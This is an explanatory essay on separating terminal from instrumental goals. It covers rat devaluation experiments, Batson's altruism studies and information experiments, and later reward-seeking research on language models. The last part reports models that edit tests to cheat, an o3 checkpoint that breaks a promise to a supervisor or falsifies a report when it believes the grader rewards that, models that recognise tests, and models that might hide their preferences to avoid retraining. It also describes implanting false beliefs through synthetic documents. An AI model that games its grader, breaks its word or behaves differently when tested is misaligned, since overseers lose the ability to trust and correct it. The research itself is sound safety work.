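In the second test, contingency degradation, the food stays as good as before but no longer depends on the lever. In 1980 Lynn Hammond fixed the probability that a rat's first press in any second would produce a reward. He then added a probability of a free reward at the end of any second without a press. When the two probabilities were equal, pressing did not affect how much reward a rat received, and rats that had learned to press before the free rewards began did not keep pressing.

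Rats that press a lever less often once free food is added may simply be busy eating. Perez and Dickinson describe a 1998 experiment in which Bernard Balleine and Dickinson dealt with this problem. Each press produced food with a probability of 0.05. The researchers then added free food, with a probability of 0.05 in every second without a press. Some rats got the same food free that they earned by pressing, while others got a different food.

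For the rats that got the same food either way, d fell to 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. The others could still get more of one food by pressing, so d for that food was still 0.05. Free food arrived at the same rate for both groups, but the rats given a different free food pressed more. This suggests that the rats had learned what their presses achieved. The group that received only one food may also have grown tired of it, in which case w_E would have fallen along with d.

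Contingency degradation changes a rat's belief about what pressing a lever does, but it also changes what pressing the lever really does, so it is not a belief intervention in the sense used so far. The researcher has to change the lever and wait for the rat to find out, because a rat learns what a lever does by using it.

What the rat learns also depends on how it earns its food. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing food, so pressing twice as fast brings twice as much. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after some time and the next press collects it, so pressing faster soon brings hardly any more. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues trained rats on the two schedules and matched the chance of food per press. When they devalued the food, only the ratio-trained rats pressed less. In 2001 Phil Reed found a similar difference in people who pressed a space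 bar in a fictional investment task. They judged pressing more effective under a ratio schedule than under an interval one, even when the chance of a reward per press was the same.

Perez and Dickinson conclude that animals learn an action's effects from the correlation between how often they perform it and how often rewards arrive. On this account, the interval-trained rats had little reason to think that pressing produced food, even though every pellet they ate had followed a press.

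### When the rat keeps pressing

After devaluation, the ratio-trained rats in the 1983 experiment didn't stop pressing altogether, but continued at about the same rate as the interval-trained rats. Perez and Dickinson attribute the remaining presses to habit, which they think adds to goal-directed pressing instead of replacing it. A habit is a direct association between a situation and a response. Food strengthens the association each time it follows the response, but the association contains no information about the food, so a later change in the food's value can't affect it.

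In 1982 Adams reported that rats trained for a long time kept pressing the lever after he devalued the food. Bouton (2021) notes in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that such a rat keeps pressing even though it would reject the pellet if offered it. In the formula, a habit looks just like w_M, because both remain when w_E or d falls to zero. So devaluation alone can't show whether a rat presses out of habit or because it enjoys pressing.

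Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that shows how further changes can help. A small light regularly came on before food, and the pigeon began to peck at the light. The researchers then cancelled the food on every trial in which the pigeon pecked. The light stopped signalling food, and the pecking died out. Once it had, food followed the light again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

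Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had suggested that animals in such experiments might still reasonably believe that their approach works, because they sometimes get food. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the pigeon starts pecking again because food has arrived on trials when it did not peck, so pecking is not a sensible means of getting food. The pigeon doesn't seem to be pecking out of simple fondness for it either, since there would be no reason for a fondness to come and go with the food.

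Long training doesn't always produce a habit. Bouton reports that rats free to press a lever throughout a session can form one after about 360 rewarded presses. But when his group rewarded presses only while a 30-second tone was on, devaluing the reward still reduced pressing after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. Only about half of the tones in that procedure brought a reward. When every tone brought one, the rats formed a habit, even though they had the same number of rewarded presses as rats rewarded in half the tones. Bouton suggests that animals attend less to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable.

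Perez and Dickinson explain the effect of long training differently. As a rat's pressing rate becomes steadier, the rat has fewer chances to notice that pressing more brings more food. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which food became available at fixed intervals for some rats and at random intervals for others. Rats on a fixed schedule pause after each pellet and speed up as the next one approaches, so their pressing rate keeps varying. After long training, these rats were still sensitive to devaluation, while those on the random schedule weren't.

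Habits can also be reversed. Bouton found that a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward could make pressing depend on the value of the food again. A rat may therefore fail the devaluation test in one box and pass it in another.

Researchers have had trouble producing habits in people through long training. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues did find that people who had practised longer were more likely to keep working for a food they no longer wanted. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five later experiments, two of which used Tricomi's task. Participants in all five kept responding to some extent for devalued outcomes, but longer training did not increase this. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* describes three experiments in which pressing a key first raised the chance of a reward and later lowered it. Participants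 who had practised for three days reduced their pressing as much as those who had practised less.

*The evaluation of devaluation* suggests why people sometimes appear to act from habit even after little training. Experimenters usually devalue a snack by asking participants to eat a lot of it, but they can't force anyone to keep eating, and some people are embarrassed to overeat. A participant who still wants the snack has a reason to keep working for it, just as Ann still had a reason to pay for a swim while she half-believed that it helped her sleep. A version of the experiment that used money instead of food avoided some of these problems and again found no effect of longer training.

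### Does empathy produce altruism?

In the rat experiments, researchers usually assume that food is the end and ask whether pressing is a means to it. The social psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades studying a harder case, where the possible end is another person's welfare. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that feeling empathy for someone in need makes people want to help for that person's sake. Egoists reply that people who feel empathy also have more to gain by helping. They may want to stop feeling upset, to avoid blame, or to enjoy the other person's recovery.

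These replies all treat the other person's welfare as a means, but to different ends. For each end, Batson varied how much helping contributed to it and checked whether people who felt empathy helped less when it contributed less.

**Escape from distress.** In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), Batson, Duncan and colleagues had 44 women watch a student called Elaine receive uncomfortable electric shocks. The women thought they were watching live, but Elaine was an actor on videotape. To vary empathy, the researchers gave each woman a questionnaire suggesting that Elaine's values and interests were very similar to her own or very different. Some women knew they would have to watch only the first two rounds of shocks, while others expected to watch all of them. After the second round, the experimenter asked each woman whether she would take Elaine's place.

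If people help only to end their own distress, they should help less when they can simply leave. The table gives the share of women in each group who offered to take the remaining shocks.

| | Could leave after two rounds | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

The chance to leave greatly reduced helping among women with low empathy but didn't reduce it among women with high empathy. Each group had only 11 women, so helping rates of 91 and 82 percent differ by one person.

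**Fear of disapproval.** Empathy may lead people to help by making them more afraid of being judged if they refuse. In *Social Evaluation and the Empathy-Altruism Hypothesis* (1986), Fultz, Batson and colleagues had participants read notes from Janet, a lonely student, and asked whether they would spend time with her. Some believed that neither Janet nor the experimenter would know their answers. If fear of disapproval explained the effect of empathy, secrecy should have removed it. But among participants who thought their answers were secret, those with high empathy still offered more time than those with low empathy.

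People can feel guilty about refusing to help even if nobody finds out. In *Five Studies Testing Two New Egoistic Alternatives to the Empathy-Altruism Hypothesis* (1988), Batson, Dyck and colleagues therefore gave some participants an excuse not to help by showing them that most people before them had refused. Participants with low empathy helped much less when they had this excuse, but it made little difference to those with high empathy.

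One of the five studies resembles the guarantee test for intention described in the previous section. Participants expected to perform a task that would spare another person from shocks, but some then learned that the person would not receive shocks anyway. If they had wanted the satisfaction of helping, this news should have disappointed them. Participants with high empathy were about as pleased when the person was spared by chance as when they had prevented the shocks themselves.

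People who feel empathy may help because they look forward to sharing the other person's relief. Batson, Batson and colleagues tested this in *Empathic Joy and the Empathy-Altruism Hypothesis* (1991). In one experiment, only some participants expected to hear later how the person was doing. If participants were helping to get good news, those who expected no news should have helped less. But participants with high empathy helped at least as often when they expected no news.

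In two further experiments, participants watched an interview with someone in need, then chose between watching a later interview with the same person and one with somebody else. Before choosing, they learned that the person had a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of improving substantially by the later interview. People who wanted to enjoy good news should have chosen the same person more often as the chance of improvement rose. Participants with high empathy showed no such steady rise. But these experiments measured curiosity about the person rather than willingness to help.

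**Relief from sadness.** Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. In *Empathy-Based Helping* (1987), they gave participants a placebo and told some of them that it would fix their mood for about half an hour. Anyone who believed this could not expect to feel better by helping. Participants with high empathy helped less when they thought their mood was fixed, as the egoistic explanation predicted. The following year, David Schroeder and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found that this belief made little difference to helping.

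### Objections to the altruism experiments

In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argue that Batson's results don't refute egoism. A woman who leaves stops seeing Elaine, but she may expect to keep thinking about her. If empathy makes the memory more painful, a purely selfish person with high empathy could have a good reason to help even though she is free to leave.

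Stocks, Lishner and Decker tested the objection that empathic people help in order to escape distressing memories in *Altruism or Psychological Escape* (2009). Participants heard about Katie Banks, a student struggling to support her younger brother and sister after their parents died. Some were told that a memory-training session would soon make them forget her story, and others were told that it would make them remember it. Participants with high empathy were still willing to help when they were told they would forget. This answers the objection to the extent that participants believed the training would work.

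The memory training and the mood drug were belief interventions in the strict sense. The training didn't erase anything and the drug was a placebo, so only the participants' expectations changed. Permission to leave and a promise of secrecy are closer to incentive interventions, because an experimenter could really offer them and they would change the consequences of refusing to help. But even these conditions worked mostly through false beliefs, since Elaine didn't actually need help and there were no further shocks to watch.

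Testing one selfish motive at a time can't rule out that people have several. Like the woman who donated to charity for three reasons, someone might help Elaine to avoid both a painful memory and guilt, and would still help if an experimenter removed only one of these reasons. Removing every selfish reason at once would be a better test, but participants would have to believe several unusual things about their situation.

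Sober and Wilson think that evolution provides better evidence for altruism. A parent who cares about a child directly will look after it whenever it needs help. A parent who cares only about feeling good must also believe that helping the child will bring that feeling, and will neglect the child without that belief. Natural selection should therefore favour direct concern, because it is more reliable.

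In *Evolution, Altruism and Cognitive Architecture* (2007), the philosopher Stephen Stich replies that selection could have made the belief itself reliable. People may have some beliefs that hardly respond to evidence, and the belief that helping one's child feels good could be one of them. If somebody helps because of a belief that no evidence can shift, an experiment will fail to change the belief, the helping will continue, and an instrumental goal will look terminal. The researcher therefore has to check that the belief has changed.

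Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder review the evidence in *Altruism* (2010). They think Batson's group has made real progress and weakened several egoistic explanations, but has not settled whether people are ever truly altruistic.

Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1997 that empathy makes people see part of themselves in the other person, so that helping the other is partly helping oneself. In *Digital Altruists* (2018), McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues tested this and other explanations in a large preregistered online experiment. Participants who felt more concern for a distressed person were more supportive of that person, and feelings of overlap between self and other didn't explain this.

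The same experiment showed a problem with a common way of varying empathy, in which researchers ask some participants to imagine how a person feels and others to stay objective. McAuliffe and colleagues added a group with no instructions. Compared with that group, participants told to stay objective clearly felt less concern, but those told to imagine the person's feelings did not clearly feel more. When a study compares only the first two groups, the "high empathy" group may therefore be reacting normally, and the difference may come from reduced concern in the group told to stay objective.

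### Correcting people's beliefs at random

Economists have developed a way to change people's beliefs without lying to them. In an information experiment, researchers ask people what they believe about some fact, give the correct answer to a randomly chosen group, and compare what that group does with what the others do. The study of college majors was similar but recorded only students' stated plans.

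*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) also measured behaviour. By custom, husbands in Saudi Arabia had the final say on whether their wives worked. A husband might keep his wife at home because he thinks women should not have jobs, or because he expects other men to disapprove if she works. In the second case, keeping her at home is a means of protecting his reputation.

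The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and asked them privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. About 87 percent said yes, but roughly three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their session had said yes. The researchers then told a random half of the men the true number.

Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Of the men who had learned the true number, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of those who had not. The researchers contacted the men again three to five months later. In the informed group, 16 percent of wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent in the uninformed group, and 6 percent had been to an interview, compared with 1 percent. The experiment did not show a clear difference in how many wives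 had found a job outside the home.

The information changed neither the service nor what other men thought, so the result suggests that some husbands had held back because they expected disapproval. Because the result is an average over all the informed men, it doesn't show which husbands these were. A man who still chose the gift card may have opposed women's work, wanted the gift card, or had a wife who didn't want a job.

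The number could have changed other beliefs. A husband who learned that most men support women's work might conclude that employers treat women well, or that a job would be good for his family. He might sign up for either reason, even if he had never worried about his reputation. In *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (2023), Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart recommend measuring such related beliefs so that researchers can see what else the information changed.

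Participants may also guess what the researchers want and try to oblige, which economists call an experimenter demand effect. A man who has just heard that most others support women's work may suspect that the researchers hope he will sign up. This effect is less likely to explain a job application months later than a choice made on the spot, although the researchers still relied on the husbands' reports.

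In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth estimated how large such effects might be. They told some participants that they expected them to choose a higher number, and told others that they expected a lower one. People who respond only slightly to an open hint are unlikely to respond much more to a wish they have to guess, so these responses can be used to bound demand effects. Across 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which suggests that demand effects are usually modest. They might still account for the whole result of an information experiment that finds a small effect.

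Batson's experiments have the same problem. A participant asked to imagine Katie's feelings could easily guess that the researchers hoped she would help. The experiments also relied on participants believing false stories, which some people see through. A woman who suspects that Elaine is an actor can offer to take her shocks, thinking she probably won't receive any. If the researchers exclude everyone who admits suspicion, the remaining participants may be more trusting than average, and perhaps more helpful.

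Deception can also affect later studies. In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (2008), Jamison, Karlan and Schechter deceived some participants in one experiment, then invited everyone back for another that appeared unrelated. The deception affected who returned and how some of them behaved. Many economists avoid deception because participants who expect to be lied to may not believe accurate information either.

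However, experiments that give people only true information can change fewer beliefs. Bursztyn and colleagues could correct the men who underestimated support for women working, but they could not truthfully persuade anyone that nobody cared what his wife did. A man who had already guessed the right number learned nothing new, so his behaviour did not show what he would do if he believed something else.

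## Changing a language model's beliefs to learn what it pursues

A researcher can copy a language model, give the two copies opposite beliefs, and set both the same task. This comes close to giving one agent two opposite beliefs and seeing what it does in each case, which Bursztyn and colleagues couldn't do with a Saudi husband's beliefs about his neighbours. The beliefs can also be false, but the difficulty is getting the model to hold them.

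In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Developers then train it further to do useful work. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. A model that has learned to write good code this way may do so because its developers and users want good code, or because graders reward it.

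### Implanting a belief with invented documents

The simplest way to change a model's belief is to state the new one in the prompt, as Ward and colleagues did when they told GPT-4 that an ambulance was on its way. But the model may treat the statement as part of a story, an instruction to play along, or a sign that somebody is testing it.

Synthetic document finetuning trains the claim into the model instead. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to make Meta's Llama 3.3 70B believe that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They started with several paragraphs describing a world in which this is true, including background and supporting reasons. A language model then listed kinds of documents that such a world would contain, such as textbooks and news articles, came up with specific examples, and wrote and revised them. The researchers trained Llama to predict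 the text of 40,000 of these documents, each preceded by a marker, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the marker and the web pages, Llama tended to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.

Slocum and colleagues judged the depth of a belief in three ways. They checked whether the model used the belief in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They challenged the belief by telling the model that someone had trained it on something false, or by having another model argue against the claim over four turns. And they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's internal activity whether it represented a statement as true or false.

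They tried this with 24 false claims, from plausible news to obvious nonsense. A persuasive prompt led the model to use a claim in related tasks, but the model often gave it up when challenged. Editing the parts of the model that store a particular fact worked poorly throughout. The model usually kept beliefs implanted with documents when challenged, and a reasoning model rarely abandoned them when given more time to think.

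Models held beliefs less firmly when the claims contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. A researcher who had given it only the physics problems would have overestimated how firmly it held the belief.

Ordinary probes classified most implanted claims as true, but probes trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements succeeded with most of the claims and failed only with the most plausible. Their success doesn't prove that the model disbelieved those claims, because the probes may have picked up on other differences. For example, the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

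### Beliefs placed in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning requires a new round of training for every set of beliefs. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, putting the relevant claim in the tags before each document, and then tested it on new claims.

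A response counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions, an untrained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, did this 9 percent of the time. After training on 100 claims the rate was 65 percent, and after 10,000 it was 86 percent. But when a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources stated the opposite, it backed down more often than models finetuned on the individual claim. A larger, 27-billion-parameter model acted on the claims in about 90 percent of responses, but at most 20 percent of its responses did so without citing the prompt, so it was mostly following the tag.

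Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the smaller model for using a claim without mentioning where it came from. This raised its scores, but they warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more than before. They don't say that their models believed claims about their own situation, such as who grades them and what the grader likes, because they measured only whether behaviour changed.

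They also found that finetuning on a single claim made models worse at telling real things from fictional ones, including invented places the models had never encountered. A model changed in this way may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the belief the researcher meant to implant.

### Does the model believe anything?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take the practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. To use this test, we need some idea of what the agent wants. We can usually guess that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and infer its beliefs from how it pursues them. With a language model, we are often unsure of both the beliefs and the goals, as the researcher was with Eva's umbrella.

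A model's beliefs also depend heavily on its prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, it kept to this identity under ordinary questioning, and they think its belief about itself had really changed. In other conversations, Gemini played characters such as a secret service agent hiding a security breach, which could look much like a false belief. But when they told it that it could stop roleplaying and asked about itself, it almost always said it was Gemini.

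Smith and colleagues add that finetuning doesn't remove the problem, since a researcher has to check an implanted belief the same way as any other. They suggest studying models that take actions, such as writing and running code, because in a plain conversation what a model says differs little from what it does.

### Serving the grader or the developer

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) implanted beliefs in coding models to investigate what the models pursue. The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They use "grader" for whatever judges the model's output, including a test's scoring program or a monitor that watches the model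 after release.

Developers design graders to reward the behaviour they want. As long as they succeed, a model that tries to do what its developers want will produce the same code as a reward-seeker, which tries to do what its grader rewards. Training on a wider range of tasks may not help, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader gets full marks, so training doesn't correct it. The two models behave differently only when they believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

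Some models write about their graders in the reasoning they produce before answering. In one case, a user asked for an odd number, but a note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model decided to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues don't rely on such passages to measure reward-seeking, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down, and what it writes often doesn't determine what it does.

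Samuel Marks and colleagues had already used synthetic documents in a similar way in 2025, with a model they had trained to have a hidden objective. The documents taught it which outputs get high scores from reward models, the programs that score outputs during training. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model's behaviour then changed to match. This shows that beliefs about scoring can change how a model with a suitable goal behaves, but it leaves open whether ordinary training produces such a goal, because the researchers had trained this one in.

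### Why one belief was not enough

Højmark and colleagues needed behaviour that was easy to count and had no right answer, so they chose three style choices in the programming language Python. A programmer can build a list in one line with a list comprehension, or step by step with a for-loop. Text can go in single or double quotation marks. A program can catch errors and carry on, or stop at the first error.

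The researchers first used documents to teach each model which coding style one party preferred. The party was OpenAI's grader, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, or the European Union, which the documents falsely said had passed a law on coding style. They tried this on models they had trained to please a particular party, so they knew that documents about that party should have the largest effect. But the models changed their style by about the same amount whichever party the documents described.

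The models' written reasoning showed why. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership had learned from the documents that EU law favoured list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want its code to comply, so it used them. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. A model that cared only about users might reasonably guess that users like what the grader rewards, so belief transfer need not be a fault in the model or the method. The Saudi husbands may similarly have drawn further conclusions from a single number.

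The solution was to teach one copy of the model that the grader prefers list comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, and to teach another copy the reverse. If the first copy uses more list comprehensions than the second, the reason can't be that it thinks users want them.

The researchers used about 4,600 documents for each preference and matched the amount of text for the two parties. The documents described what each party liked but never showed a model acting on those preferences, because the model being trained might have imitated the example. The researchers also left out the marker and the ordinary web pages that Slocum and colleagues had used, so that the model would recall the beliefs more readily during coding tasks.

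### The contrastive gap

Let f be a style, ¬f its opposite, G the grader and D the other party. R(G_f, D_¬f) is the share of solutions that use f when the model believes that the grader prefers f and the other party prefers ¬f. The contrastive gap is:

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

Suppose the copy that believes the grader likes list comprehensions uses them in 80 percent of its solutions, and the copy with the reverse beliefs uses them in 30 percent. The gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. It would be negative if the model followed users instead, and zero if the model just liked list comprehensions, because both copies would then use them equally often.

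A style that already appears in 95 percent of solutions can rise by at most 5 points, however much the model cares about the grader. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues therefore use log-odds, where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)):

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f)

In the example, 80 percent becomes 1.39 and 30 percent becomes −0.85, so the log-odds gap is about 2.2.

### Tests on models with known targets

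To check the measurement, Højmark and colleagues made three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every gap favoured the party the model had learned to please. For example, when the grader and users had opposite preferences about list comprehensions, the grader-pleasing model's gap was 81 points.

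The user-pleasing model did less well. On the other three sets of tasks, its average gap slightly favoured the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues point out that the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and that the user-pleasing model had learned its target least well. Training had moved the gap towards users on all four sets of tasks, which supports their explanation. Still, someone who didn't know the model's history would have concluded from three of the four results that it slightly favoured the grader, so a change in the gap is better evidence than the gap itself.

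Besides changing the models' beliefs, the finetuning seems to have weakened the goals it was supposed to reveal. In separate tests in which the parties wanted different things, the three models acted for their targets 67 to 72 percent of the time before learning the new beliefs and 37 to 46 percent afterward. They still acted for their targets more often than for either other party.

The researchers also could not check the models' beliefs independently of their goals. When asked directly what each party preferred, the leadership-pleasing model was almost always right about the leadership but gave the EU's preference correctly only 27 percent of the time. The researchers examined 312 of its answers about the EU more closely. In 18 percent of them, the model recalled both preferences correctly, reasoned about what the leadership would want, and then gave the leadership's preference. When the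 researchers trained the model on the EU documents alone, it answered correctly almost every time. It had been able to learn the belief, but its goal affected what it reported.

### Reward-seeking during the training of o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to o3, one of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. They used four checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training. All four came from a reinforcement learning run that was meant to increase the model's abilities and included no safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, to cover every pair of parties, every style and both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

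On average, the grader's lead over every other party grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while the gaps between users, leadership and the EU changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks, but on a set of tasks involving ethical dilemmas the gap between grader and users probably shrank.

They also tested something more serious than coding style, using only the earliest and latest checkpoints. In this test, the model needs a certain editing tool to finish a programming task, but it can get permission to proceed only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy had learned the reverse.

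| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint tended to do what it believed the grader wanted. It usually broke its promise when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and usually kept it when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though the leadership wanted the task finished in that case. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result.

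The early checkpoint broke its promise far less often after it was given either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest overall. This doesn't easily explain the difference between the two copies, since both were given text about honesty, but it does mean that neither 87 nor 9 percent is a good estimate of how often the original checkpoint would break a promise.

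A later checkpoint might also show a larger gap because it makes better use of the documents. Late copies did mention the implanted preferences more often in their reasoning. When the researchers counted only solutions whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly, the average gap still grew, but few early solutions met that condition. The gap also grew when they compared solutions with similar amounts of reasoning. Both early and late checkpoints answered direct questions about the grader's preference almost perfectly.

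Recall poses another difficulty, because the o3 copies often mentioned the grader's preferences in their reasoning but hardly ever mentioned anyone else's. If a model recalls only that the grader likes single quotes, it may assume that the leadership does too, and belief transfer returns. The check on recall doesn't rule this out, because it included solutions that recalled only one party's preference. But a model can use a belief without writing it down, and thinking mostly about the grader may be a sign of reward-seeking, since the models with known targets also recalled their own target's preferences best.

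### Models that learned to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had trained on programming tasks scored by automatic tests. Both models learned to cheat by editing the tests. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

For list comprehensions on short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents mentioned none of the tricks these models had learned, so the increases suggest that the models had become more responsive to graders in general. Redwood's researchers already had the independent impression that gpt-oss-120b became more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi.

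Kimi's smaller increase is harder to interpret. Each rate came from a single round of finetuning. When Højmark and colleagues repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates varied by up to 6 points, even though the five rounds shared most of their documents. The views of OpenAI's leadership are also less relevant to Kimi than to an OpenAI model, so the contrast may have affected Kimi's behavior less.

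This is one case of a mismatch between the concepts in the documents and those the model uses. The documents about users, for instance, described the worldwide community of people who write code with AI assistants, but a model trained to please its user may care about the person in the current conversation rather than this community. Højmark and colleagues expect larger models to have more general concepts that are easier to match, but think long reinforcement learning could give a model concepts that ordinary documents can't express.

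The researchers had to adjust the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably. If it found no gap in an unfamiliar model, they couldn't tell whether the model was not reward-seeking or the documents had failed to work. Their evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks.

### When the model recognizes the test

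Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the two opposed preferences in the prompt, which takes much less work. When they instructed o3 checkpoints to please a particular party, this method reliably identified that party. Without such an instruction, both the early and the late checkpoint leaned towards the grader, but this tendency didn't grow during training, and in many comparisons it shrank.

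They think the prompt revealed that the model was being tested. In one transcript, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, treated the conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote its code in the users' style. In another, a model reasoned that it should follow users because graders would reward that. Its behaviour would have counted as serving users, even though it said it was trying to please a grader.

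Højmark and colleagues reject the prompt version partly because it didn't show the increase they expected. That reason is circular, because the finetuning version was meant to test whether there was an increase. They do have other evidence that reasoning about graders became more common during the same run.

Finetuning removes the obvious clue from the prompt, but a model might still notice that its beliefs are odd. A search of about 80,000 solutions for signs of this found one in which the model wondered whether the information about the grader was a red herring. The search could find only doubts that a model had written down. The researchers warn that a more capable model might realize that someone had changed its beliefs and hide its real preferences.

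### A second belief intervention

Højmark and colleagues state that their definition doesn't distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seeking. A terminal reward-seeker wants the grader's approval for its own sake, while an instrumental one wants approval in order to protect something else, for example because a low score might lead to training that changes its goals. Both follow the grader as long as the grader's scores matter. In one late transcript, graders are described as the model's top priority, but that doesn't show whether the model wanted approval for its own sake.

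Let M be the grader's approval and E be whatever the model expects approval to bring. Approval is then worth w_M + d × w_E to the model, where d is the difference that approval makes to E. This is the same formula as for the value of a swim to the hotel guests. The contrastive experiment changed which coding style the model expected to earn approval, but it didn't change d.

Højmark and colleagues note that an instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to satisfy graders that can no longer affect anything it cares about. This suggests a second intervention, which they did not carry out. A researcher would keep the opposed preferences and also make the model believe that the grader's approval has no further consequences. The documents might say that a program deletes the grader's scores before anyone reads them, so the scores influence neither training nor release. The documents would still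 have to say that the grader scores each solution and describe what it likes. Otherwise they would remove the model's belief in the approval along with its belief in the consequences. Kenton and colleagues made the same cut to the mouse's position, but this one changes only the model's beliefs.

The predictions are easiest to state if the model chooses like the noisy planner in inverse planning, so that its log-odds of using a style are β times the style's advantage in value. Let t be how much more it likes f than ¬f, g what the grader's approval is worth to it, and u what the other party's approval is worth. Then:

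Log-odds of f when the grader prefers f: β × (t + g − u)

Log-odds of f when the grader prefers ¬f: β × (t − g + u)

Contrastive gap: 2β × (g − u)

The model's own taste, t, cancels out. But g is the sum w_M + d × w_E, so the gap alone can't show how much of g is terminal. In the invented example below, β is 1, the leadership's approval is worth 1, and the grader's approval is worth 3 to each model as long as that approval has consequences.

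| Why the model wants the grader's approval | w_M | d × w_E | Gap against leadership | Gap against leadership after the cut | Gap after the cut against a party the model ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For its own sake | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| For its consequences | 0 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| For both | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

All three models have the same gap at first. After the cut, the terminal reward-seeker still follows the grader, while the instrumental one follows the leadership. The model with both motives still values the grader's approval for its own sake, but it shows no gap between the grader and the leadership because it now values their approval equally. To detect the remaining terminal motive, the researcher should also test the grader against something the model hardly cares about, which may be true of EU law in coding tasks.

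Real results could still be ambiguous. If the gap stayed the same, the model might want approval for its own sake, or it might not have believed the documents, since scores had in fact changed it throughout its training and beliefs that contradict what a model knows best are the hardest to implant. Even a small doubt could matter if the model cared enough about avoiding retraining. If avoiding retraining were worth 100 to the model, and it still thought approval raised its chance of avoiding retraining by 3 percentage points, approval would be worth 3, the same as before the cut.

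The gap could also persist because of a habit. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened a routine of working out what the grader wants and doing it, just as food strengthened lever pressing in rats. This routine would adapt to new beliefs about the grader's preferences, so it would be much harder to distinguish from a terminal goal than the rats' habit was. The documents might also have left out a consequence of scoring well. For example, a model might want a high score because it takes the score as evidence that its code works.

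If the gap disappeared, the model might have been seeking approval only for its consequences. But a terminal reward-seeker could also look instrumental if its idea of reward was a score that changes it through training, because documents describing scores that change nothing would have taken away the end itself. The documents might also have made the grader seem unimportant, so that the model stopped thinking about the grader's preferences while coding. Or the model might have followed the grader as a guide to what its developers wanted, and concluded from the deleted scores that they didn't trust the grader. A model that wanted to avoid retraining might also follow the leadership because it suspected a test.

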